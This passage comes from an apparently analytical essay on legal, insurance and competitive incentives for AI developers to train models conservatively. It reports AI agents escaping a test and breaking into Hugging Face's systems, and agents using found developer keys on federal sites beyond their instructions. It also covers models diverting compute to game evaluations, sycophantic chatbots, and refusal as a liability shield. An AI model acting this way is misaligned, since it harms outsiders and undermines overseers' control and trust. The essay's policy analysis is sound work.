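L = ℓ × min(H, A)

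For a comparison of two versions of a model, ℓ is the extra chance of liability that comes with the more aggressive one.

The hypothetical company from the first section gains $10 million from the aggressive version. When the victims are strangers, the harm has a 20% chance of being discovered and the company expects to lose $4 million in future business, so restraint is profitable only if L exceeds $6 million. Suppose the harm is $500 million and a court holds the company liable in one in ten discovered cases. Then ℓ is 20% × 10% = 2%.

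| Company's assets | Most that victims can collect | Expected legal cost L | Expected loss, dR + L | More profitable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $500 million | $10 million | $14 million | Conservative |
| $300 million | $300 million | $6 million | $10 million | Equal |
| $200 million | $200 million | $4 million | $8 million | Aggressive |
| $50 million | $50 million | $1 million | $5 million | Aggressive |

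If the harm were $5 billion instead, the bottom three rows would not change. The company with $200 million would still expect to lose $8 million, although its model could now do ten times as much damage. The table may also slightly overstate the effect of liability. If a judgment closed the company, it would lose its future business only once, but the sum dR + L may count some of that loss twice.

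Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies and people that are "judgment-proof", meaning that they can't pay in full what a court awards. Shavell (2005) concludes that they take too little care and also engage in the dangerous activity too often. An AI company with few assets may therefore train too aggressively and also release models that it should have kept back.

The legal rule can determine whether a developer that can't cover the full harm takes care. In the opening example, where restraint cost $3 million and cut the risk of a $100 million harm from 5% to 1%, suppose the developer has only $70 million. Under strict liability, it keeps training, because it expects to pay $3.5 million in damages if it does and to lose $3.7 million in revenue and damages if it stops early. Under negligence, it stops early, because a careful company owes no damages and stopping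 therefore costs it only the $3 million. This developer takes care under negligence once its assets exceed $60 million, but under strict liability only once they exceed $75 million. This result doesn't always hold, as *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability can produce more care when precautions cost money.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, at least in the traditional sense. They could pay for most of the harms that people have sued over so far. A start-up that trains an openly available model hard for user approval could not pay for them. A wealthy company can also limit what it would have to pay by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little. No company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

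Even a rich developer pays for only part of the harm if victims rarely win. The company with $2 billion in the table has a 20% chance of discovery, so the expected harm is at least $100 million, but its expected legal cost is $10 million. To make up the difference, a court would have to award ten times the harm in the cases victims win, which would be $5 billion, more than the company has.

### Testing for effects on other people

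A developer has to find out that a model is dangerous before it can decide to hold it back. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse when a developer would choose to seek that information. In their model, one developer can release an AI system to everybody at once or try it first on a limited group, which they call beta testing. A larger test is more likely to reveal the system's risks, but it also does more harm if the system is dangerous. After the test, the developer decides whether to release the system fully or withdraw it.

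Let v be what the system is worth to a user, after subtracting any harm to that user, and let e be the expected harm that one person's use does to each member of the public. There are N people in the population. The developer feels a fraction χ of the harm that one ordinary person feels. Leaving aside what a test would reveal, it releases the system if

v ≥ χe

but release benefits society as a whole only if

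v ≥ (N + χ)e

Suppose a system is worth $20 to each user in a population of 1,000, and its developer suffers as much harm as anyone else (χ = 1). The developer releases the system untested unless it expects harm above $20 per person. Society would want the system tested or withdrawn once expected harm exceeded about two cents per person. If the developer bears none of the harm, it never tests for effects on outsiders.

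Full liability would close this gap if the developer and society agreed about the risks. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than society. A developer that puts its chance of liability at 0.5% when the true chance is 2% behaves as if L were a quarter of its real value. Raising damages would help on average, but nobody outside the company knows how optimistic it is, so nobody can calculate the right increase.

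They therefore recommend that a regulator require testing and then approve or reject the release. An earlier version of the paper, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found instead that approval alone was not enough, because developers would still build systems that were too risky. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even when damages couldn't exceed the developer's revenue. In that version, everybody agreed about the risks, and the developer also chose how novel its system would be. The case for liability therefore depends partly on whether developers are reckless because they don't have to pay for harm or because they don't expect any.

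Both versions assume a well-meaning regulator and a test that can reveal the harm. A small trial would probably miss rare faults, and it would miss harm to people outside the trial unless somebody looked for it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that companies will limit a launch to learn about risks. Mythos could help with cyberattacks, which a company can foresee more easily than most harms.

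The 2026 paper also covers users who overlook harm to themselves. If a chatbot gives its user $20 of enjoyment and does $8 of harm, a well-informed user would pay up to $12 for it, but one who doesn't notice the harm would pay up to $20. The developer then gains nothing by removing the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this moves the developer's choices even further from what is best for society. Flattery closely fits this pattern of enjoyment with unnoticed harm. Requiring the developer to compensate harmed users would give it a reason to prevent the $8 of harm.

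### The cases against chatbot developers

The first important American ruling concerned Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Google and the app's maker, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She allowed the product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

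The companies in Garcia v. Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle it and several similar cases, without publishing the terms. The earlier ruling shows that such a claim can survive a developer's first attempt to have it dismissed. That raises ℓ, because a developer has reason to pay to settle a case that may reach a jury. The settlement leaves other developers without a decision on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

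OpenAI now faces the largest group of cases. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, counted more than 20 pending suits against the company in June. Many private claims are coordinated in one San Francisco proceeding, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which concerns the design and release of GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding. One comes from the family of a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and the other two from adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. The plaintiffs allege negligence and defective design, and accuse OpenAI of building a product that exploits vulnerable users to keep them talking. OpenAI disputes how large a part ChatGPT played in such cases.

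On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promising safety, especially to parents, while selling a harmful product, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent.

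The complaints mostly describe how ChatGPT behaves, so matching them to decisions about training takes some interpretation.

| What the complaints attack | Decision it would affect | Who makes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and imitation of human emotion | How much weight training gives to user approval | The eight states |
| Design that keeps users talking | Whether to choose versions by how often people return | Private plaintiffs and the eight states |
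| Too little safety testing between releases | How long to test before a launch | The eight states |
| Unsafe testing of autonomous agents | How tightly to contain agents before release | Iowa, in a separate claim |
| Unfounded promises of safety | What to say in public | The eight states |

The last row shows a limit of the states' approach. If OpenAI loses because it promised too much, it can comply by training more carefully or by promising less. A developer that says almost nothing about safety would be hard to sue for deception, however aggressively it trained its models. The private claims about design affect training more directly, because a disclaimer wouldn't cure a defective design.

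The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a developer could face action even if no individual proved an injury. So far, the agency has not found that either company broke the law.

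### What the courts have not decided

No court has yet found after a trial that training a chatbot to please its users is a design defect. Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses will be hard to apply to flattery. The plaintiffs can argue that the defect is in the reward signal, which is an engineering choice. OpenAI can respond that the harm came from what the chatbot said, and that holding a company liable because its chatbot agreed with someone would punish speech.

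Causation is just as uncertain. A plaintiff has to show that the chatbot caused the harm in a particular case, and figures for all users are weak evidence about one person. OpenAI's trials of more and less flattering versions could provide better evidence than anything now public, but only the company has the data.

Another possible defence is Section 230, a law from 1996 that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. De Chiara and colleagues thought it unclear whether the law covers text that an AI system writes after learning from other people's work. Stan reports that courts have since rejected the defence for chatbots. If higher courts agree, chatbot developers will have less protection than social media companies had when the states began suing them.

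The size of any damages is unknown too. Stan puts the possible penalties in Florida's case in the billions. A developer estimating L today has hundreds of pages of allegations and no verdict. It can reasonably conclude that ℓ is no longer close to zero, but not much more.

### Hugging Face, a victim that was not a customer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not using the agents. Hugging Face had no chance to read their system card, test them or choose a more careful supplier, and none of OpenAI's customers suffered from the intrusion.

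The break-in also happened before OpenAI had sold anything. Product liability covers products a company has put on the market, so a victim of an accident during testing would probably have to rely on negligence or on laws against computer intrusion. Most safeguards that depend on buyers begin even later, at launch. A year earlier, Trout had illustrated accidents that harm outsiders with a very similar case, in which a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes.

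A developer is much more likely to be held liable for harming a victim like Hugging Face than for harm spread thinly over a million strangers, such as slightly more convincing fraud. Hugging Face has engineers who can recognise an intrusion and lawyers who can pursue a claim, and OpenAI has publicly acknowledged what happened. Courts will therefore give developers more reason to contain their agents than to prevent diffuse harm, even if the total damage is the same.

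The states cite the incident in their complaints against OpenAI, and Iowa bases a separate claim on how the company tests autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix describe the states' wider concern as agents that act deceptively or maliciously against their users' intentions. A ruling on Iowa's claim could affect decisions customers never see, including how much freedom an agent has during training.

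### The European directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to bring claims over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. As De Chiara and colleagues explain, it extends strict liability to software and AI systems. The product must still have a defect, but the victim need not show that the developer was careless.

The directive also covers medically recognised harm to psychological health, which could include a psychosis that a chatbot helped to cause. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, so a victim who can't interpret training records may still win.

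Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to claim under other laws. The directive also excludes damage to property that people use solely for their work. De Chiara and colleagues also note that the EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced a presumption of fault for a broad range of damage.

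These rules will affect training only if developers can't easily treat Europe separately. A developer could offer Europeans a more cautious version, much as OpenAI already lets users choose between personalities. But training and testing another version costs money, so a company may prefer to make one careful model for everybody. The EU's member states also have to write the directive into their own laws, and no court has yet applied it to a chatbot.

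### When insurers make companies safer

Liability insurance could weaken all of these incentives, because the insurer pays for the harm. Economists call the resulting carelessness moral hazard. Insurers try to prevent it by charging risky customers more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Trout argues that these efforts can do more good than the insurance does harm only where something has already gone wrong with a company's incentives and insurers have the means to correct it.

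The standard example is a judgment-proof company, which couldn't pay for all the damage it might cause. The company with $200 million in the table above expects to pay $4 million for a possible harm of $500 million. Insurance for the whole amount would cost at least $10 million a year, so the company wouldn't buy it voluntarily. If the law required the insurance, and the insurer waived the $10 million for the conservative version, restraint would become more profitable, as it is for a richer company.

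Compulsory liability insurance rewards conservative optimisation only if the insurer can tell a conservatively optimised model from one that was optimised harder. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and reduces care when they can't. Restraint in training is hard to observe, so an insurer would need the same access to records as an independent verifier.

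Trout expects insurers to add little to the safety of customers, because market pressure already protects them to some extent, though poorly against flattery. He thinks insurers could do more to prevent rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Managers who change jobs every few years have little reason to worry about such events, and founders of young companies tend to be optimistic. Insurers can also pay for research that no single company would fund, as American car insurers did when they set up an institute to rate how well cars protect people in a crash.

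Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that the few largest developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they might own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it owned alone, since it would then only be insuring itself. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for AI insurance, though it did not fund the research. He reports evidence against his own position, including insurers that encouraged customers to complete checklists or hide information instead of reducing risk.

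At the end of 2025, very few insurance policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false information or copyright violations. A policy for professional errors might cover losses from an AI agent that writes faulty code, and a general liability policy might cover physical injury. But insurers were adding more exclusions for AI, and Verisk, which supplies them with standard policy wording, was preparing an exclusion for generative AI. Guerreiro and colleagues also note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies.

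Catastrophes are almost entirely uninsured, because policies typically exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one error. If the limit is $5 million, the insurer would pay at most $5 million in total for 50 lawsuits over the same error. If an insurer treated training a model that flatters users as a single error, all the families who sued over that model would share the $5 million.

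A wealthy developer still has good reason to be careful when its insurance excludes a harm, because it has to pay for that harm itself. But the insurer no longer has an interest in checking the developer's work. If a developer has few assets, the exclusion removes the only party that would have been able to pay.

### Can liability punish caution?

Some of a careful developer's precautions could help the people who sue it. In a negligence case over the April 2025 update, a lawyer could present the doubts of OpenAI's testers as proof that the company knew of the danger and ignored it. A company that had not asked testers for their views would have no such record. A developer that trains both a cautious and an aggressive version, as Meta did with its three Llama models, also gives plaintiffs an example of a safer design.

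Liability is most likely to discourage companies from keeping written records of vague warnings. A company that gets a clear test result can fix the fault, and then it has little to fear from the record. But if 50 people test a model, one of them will probably dislike something about it, and after a disaster that comment will look far more important than it did at the time. Managers who expect this may ask their staff to raise concerns by telephone, or not at all. OpenAI's experience suggests that vague concerns can be useful, since its testers correctly sensed a problem that its measurements missed.

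Strict liability reduces the problem because a company has to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it didn't know about the defect, which gives it good reason to look for faults while it can still fix them. The European rule that lets courts presume a defect when a company withholds evidence should also discourage companies from staying silent, although courts still can't obtain a warning that nobody wrote down.

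American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove fault. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. It would cover the sycophancy tests OpenAI added after the rollback, but not the doubts its testers raised before the launch. The coordinated cases against OpenAI are in California, where the state Supreme Court decided in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability.

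Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that courts find it harder to judge a new product than a familiar one. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly, a company may decide not to sell an invention that is safer overall. Chatbots that talk to people in distress are an example, because a family that loses someone can sue OpenAI, but nobody pays the company when ChatGPT helps to prevent a suicide.

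The best evidence that this happens comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what happened after the American companies that supplied plastics for implants suddenly faced a much greater risk of lawsuits. New patents for implants fell sharply compared with patents for other medical technology, while the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so they could refuse to sell to implant makers with little effect on the rest of their work.

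The study measures patents, so it can't show whether the missing implants would have been safe or useful. It is also a poor match for OpenAI, because OpenAI can't abandon chatbots as easily as a chemical company can abandon a small group of customers. A closer parallel is a developer that earns little from conversations about mental health but gets most of its lawsuits from them. Such a developer might refuse those conversations altogether.

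Having a model refuse to talk to people in distress would protect its developer in court, even if the model wasn't trained carefully. A model that answers every sad message with a helpline number may leave some people worse off, but they are unlikely to sue over help they didn't receive. Courts could reduce the incentive to refuse by comparing a chatbot with a realistic alternative, such as a more candid version the developer could have released, instead of asking only whether it ever did harm. Under that standard, OpenAI would have to defend choosing the version of ChatGPT that flattered users most, but not letting ChatGPT talk to people in distress.

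## How competition changes the incentive

Rivals affect both sides of the condition for profitable restraint, g < dR + L. They raise g, the gain from the aggressive option, because a developer that holds back may lose sales to one that doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses market share to a less cautious competitor. But rivals can also raise R, the future profit at stake if people discover a fault, because disappointed customers can switch to a competitor.

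The chance of discovery, d, largely determines which effect is stronger. If competition adds $1 to g, it must add more than 1/d dollars to R before restraint becomes more attractive. That threshold is $2 when the chance of discovery is 50% and $100 when it is 1%. Competition also cuts profit margins, so it may lower R by making a developer's reputation less valuable.

Several economic models from 2026 differ on whether competition makes AI companies safer, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about what the companies compete for and who suffers when something goes wrong.

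### A race for one large prize

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

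An invented example shows why. Two firms compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If both are careful, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 10% risk of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. A firm that speeds up raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, lowers its rival's by the same amount, and adds five points to the risk of disaster. The table shows a firm's expected earnings.

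| | Rival stays careful | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays careful | $45 billion | $34 billion |
| Firm speeds up | $51 billion | $40 billion |

Each firm expects to earn more by speeding up, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed up, and each expects $40 billion instead of the $45 billion it would expect if both were careful. A company that owned both projects would stay careful, because raising one project's chance of winning would lower the other's. It would expect $90 billion in total from care and $80 billion from haste.

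Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In an account of the paper by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Extra money always brings AGI sooner, but when the number of firms is below the same cutoff, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm can afford more of both speed and safety.

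This model describes the race to build the most powerful systems better than it describes today's subscription market, where the second-place company still earns billions of dollars and many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument therefore depends largely on how big an advantage comes from being first. If that advantage is small, a developer gains little at its rivals' expense by speeding up.

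### Companies that build on somebody else's model

In Tsoy's model, competing firms buy access to a language model from a single provider and use it to sell ordinary products. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Its cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b/Dˢ

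where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the safety penalty, D is the effective amount of safety training data, and s is how quickly more data reduces accidents. Both the agency and the provider can add to D, though the provider's data is less relevant to any one agency's work.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand by taking customers from its rivals. Customers who switch agencies add nothing to the industry's total profit, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximise that total. Firms in the AGI race also gain by winning business from rivals, but here a firm wins it by being safer.

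Tsoy's formulas show how large the effect could be when s = 1, the products are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), and the agencies supply the last of the safety data themselves. Each agency ends up with 15% more safety data than would maximise industry profit if there are two agencies, and 53% more if there are five. But each of the five has about 17% less safety data than each of the two, because the added competition lowers the profit an agency earns by cutting its costs.

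The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety work improves every agency's chatbot, but it negotiates a separate fee with each agency and captures only part of the benefit. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety work, but none has reason to pay on behalf of the rest. In the model, the provider invests more when it has more customers and when it charges a flat subscription instead of charging per token, since a per-token charge discourages agencies from using its AI.

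Conservative optimisation is mostly the provider's decision. A travel agency can add its own training and filters, but it doesn't decide how hard OpenAI or Anthropic optimised an AI model for user approval. Tsoy's encouraging result therefore applies to companies like the agency, which have less control over how conservatively the AI model is optimised. Tsoy's model also has only one provider, assumes that safety training never makes the product less useful, and excludes catastrophes.

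### Prices that discipline AI agents

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, looks inside the firm. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In this model firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem. An agent with capacity A chooses the diverted amount b to maximise

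m·Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit from the remaining useful work, f(b) is the agent's proxy score from the diverted capacity, and m is the share of profit the firm's owners can expect to keep, given the risk of disaster.

If agents everywhere divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and the scarcity of useful AI work both make each remaining unit of that work more profitable. Because the agent gives some weight to profit, it then has a stronger reason to return to useful work. Pinter calls this price discipline, and it works even if no customer detects the diversion.

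Diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and the disaster hits all firms at once. As the risk grows, m falls and useful work becomes less rewarding to the agent, while the proxy score keeps its full value, so the agent diverts even more. If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In one of Pinter's illustrations, agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The disaster in that example destroys 99% of output, and its probability under Pinter's formula is roughly 14% at the lowest level of diversion and 99% at the highest.

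Pinter chose those values to show what is possible. To find more plausible ones, Pinter asked leading language models for estimates, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with little diversion. Language models are a doubtful source for how often language models misbehave, so the exercise is exploratory, as Pinter acknowledges.

Price discipline also requires the agent to care about profit. An agent trained to value only passing its tests would ignore a change in wages. Pinter's market can therefore restrain a partly misaligned agent, but not one that aggressive optimisation has led to value only the proxy.

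### Many biased models and one user

Competition might protect a user even if every model on sale is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that this can happen when the biases cancel out. Write u for how much the user values an outcome and Uᵢ for how much the provider of model i values it. The condition is that some weighted mix of the providers' values comes close to the user's:

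|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε

The weights w can't be negative, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error in any situation.

In the paper's example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose one model scores drugs by the patient's health but adds 0.2 for those made by company X, while another does the same for company Y. An equal mix of the two adds 0.1 to both companies' drugs, which doesn't change their ranking, so the mix matches the doctor's values. When such a mix exists and some further assumptions hold, the doctor does about as well as with a perfectly aligned model in any stable outcome of the competition. In one version of the result, the user tests all the models and then works only with the best.

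Collina and colleagues tested whether such mixes exist. They had a language model play the user and judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, then produced 100 variants by rewording its instructions. The best mix of the variants matched the user much more closely than the best single variant. They found the same pattern with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls.

The condition can fail when every provider favours flattery. If one provider values accuracy plus 0.2 for agreeing with the user and another values accuracy plus 0.4 for agreeing, every mix of the two still rewards agreement, and adding more providers with the same bias doesn't help. In experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that models from several companies approved of users' behaviour far more often than human advisers did, so this bias seems widely shared. The version in which the user chooses a single model also requires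 that they can tell which model serves them best, but people in those experiments mistook agreement for impartial advice.

### One model with both answers

Competition can also make companies too slow to release AI systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release wins a larger share of the market. But release also reveals whether the system is safe, and if the two systems are similar, the second firm can learn about its own system from the first firm's experience, which gives each firm a reason to wait.

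Judged by the firms' joint profit, competition leads them to release too early when the risk is fairly low, because the lead from releasing first is worth more than the information gained by waiting. When the risk is higher, too few release, because each would rather let the other release and find out what happens. When the risk is higher still, both wait, as they would if they coordinated. The best choice for society also depends on harm to outsiders and benefits to users.

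| Model | What firms compete for | Assumption that drives the result | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Being first to AGI | Safety uses resources that could buy speed | Less safety |
| Tsoy | Customers for ordinary products | Accidents raise the firm's own costs | More safety than maximises industry profit |
| Pinter | Workers and sales | Agents value profit, but a disaster doesn't reduce their proxy score | Prices restrain diversion, and shared risk weakens the restraint |
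| Collina and colleagues | Influence over a user | Biases differ enough to cancel out | Users can do well with biased models |
| Choi and colleagues | An early lead | Rivals learn from each other's releases | Releases come too early or too late, depending on the risk |

The firms in Tsoy's model pay for their own accidents, while much of the harm in the AGI race falls on everyone. This difference affects the models' conclusions more than the number of firms does. Liability could move an AI developer closer to Tsoy's case by making it pay for harm to strangers. Choi and colleagues add that a company with no rivals times its release well if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If it keeps a fifth of the value its product creates, paying for a fifth of the damage is enough. With competitors, equal shares are not enough, because each firm still has an incentive to release too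 soon to gain an early lead.

### Lenient garages and competing hospitals

Evidence from other industries shows that what customers want matters at least as much as how many sellers they can choose from. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Drivers choose where to have their cars tested, and most just want to pass. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which put pressure on them to be lenient.

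The study did not add competitors at random, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of the result. But garages lose customers after failing their cars, which fits the competition explanation well. The study also illustrates third-party harm, because the driver of a polluting car gets a certificate while other people breathe the exhaust.

English hospitals responded to competition in the opposite way. From 2006 the National Health Service gave patients more choice of hospital for planned treatment, at prices the government fixed. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the reform, in areas where patients had several realistic alternatives and areas where they had few. Where the market was 10% less concentrated, the death rate after heart attacks fell by about 3%, and hospitals spent no more. People having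 a heart attack rarely choose their hospital, so the death rate is only a proxy for the general quality of care.

Fixed prices alone can't explain the difference, since New York also limited what garages could charge for a test. With little room to cut prices, both kinds of business competed on what their customers valued, which was good care for patients and a passing result for drivers.

Under an earlier reform, in the 1990s, English hospitals competed on price, which they negotiated with the public bodies that bought their services. These buyers couldn't see quality well, and nobody published death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition raised deaths after heart attacks, while waiting times, which buyers could see, got shorter.

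AI developers face all three situations at once. A programmer who can catch faked results is like the patient choosing a hospital, so competition should make coding assistants more honest. A user who wants to hear that they were right is more like the driver who wants a pass. OpenAI's October 2025 memo, which set a growth target for ChatGPT under heavy competitive pressure, shows how rivalry can strengthen the temptation to please such users. Rare dangerous behaviour resembles the death rates of the 1990s, which buyers couldn't see. AI developers also compete on price, so the hospital result after 2006 is an optimistic comparison even for faults that customers dislike.

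### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (September 2023) set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It implied that Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if the safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which drops the implied promise to pause and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

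The stated reason is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each does better by not cooperating. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

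In a post about the revision, Anthropic (2026) gives two further reasons. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Some safeguards for future models may also be impossible for one company to provide. The post cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible.

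According to the post, the safeguards Anthropic had already adopted, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, came at "reasonable costs". The post doesn't estimate what a pause would have cost. Rivals copied the inexpensive part. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have published such frameworks since 2023. This is evidence of what Anthropic calls a race to the top, but it happened while following the leader required little sacrifice.

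Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The promise also discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't have followed. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

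Anthropic's new policy makes some delays conditional on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, it promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety. It also promises to delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. It promises no delay when several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the case that originally worried the company. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

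Critics saw Anthropic's revision of its safety policy as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes outsiders who concluded that no AI company's safety commitments deserve trust. If many people came to think so, promises of restraint would stop earning companies trust, even companies that had kept theirs. Business customers didn't seem to mind the revision. Anthropic's share of the businesses in Ramp's data grew even faster in March than in February. The company was growing quickly for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the revision lost it no business, but it suggests that few customers had chosen Anthropic because of the promise.

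### OpenAI stops training twice

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers, or about $20 million for every $100 million OpenAI spends on running them.

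That is a lasting cost, whereas the halt was short. OpenAI also had an immediate reason to accept both. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, so it already knew that another escape could bring lawsuits and new regulation. A company that shows restraint after such an incident may be responding to a higher dR + L, rather than becoming more willing to sacrifice profit.

OpenAI's rivals didn't join its pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. If Anthropic was right, it had no reason to copy the pause, but outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was. The leading developers signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, but Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

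A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they used developer keys they had found to get Department of Education data, though they obtained only public information. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). By then, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for a general slowdown. President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

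During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, and reportedly later cancelled its release. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at the company, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is a large part of what customers pay for in an agent, so this is one of the clearest public cases of conservative optimisation.

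OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost many customers because of the delay. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its share of the businesses in Ramp's data was about the same in October as in July. However, these figures count customers rather than revenue, and a pause in training mostly affects products that customers would have bought later. OpenAI also had a strong model on sale the whole time. A smaller company that withheld its only good model could lose far more.

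*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what current safety methods can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Equally advanced firms can sustain a joint pause if they are not too far past that limit, but beyond a certain distance they race. A race remains possible even when safety research advances almost as quickly as the firms can develop AI. In this model, firms that wait for undeniable evidence of danger may by then be so far past the limit that neither has enough reason to stop.

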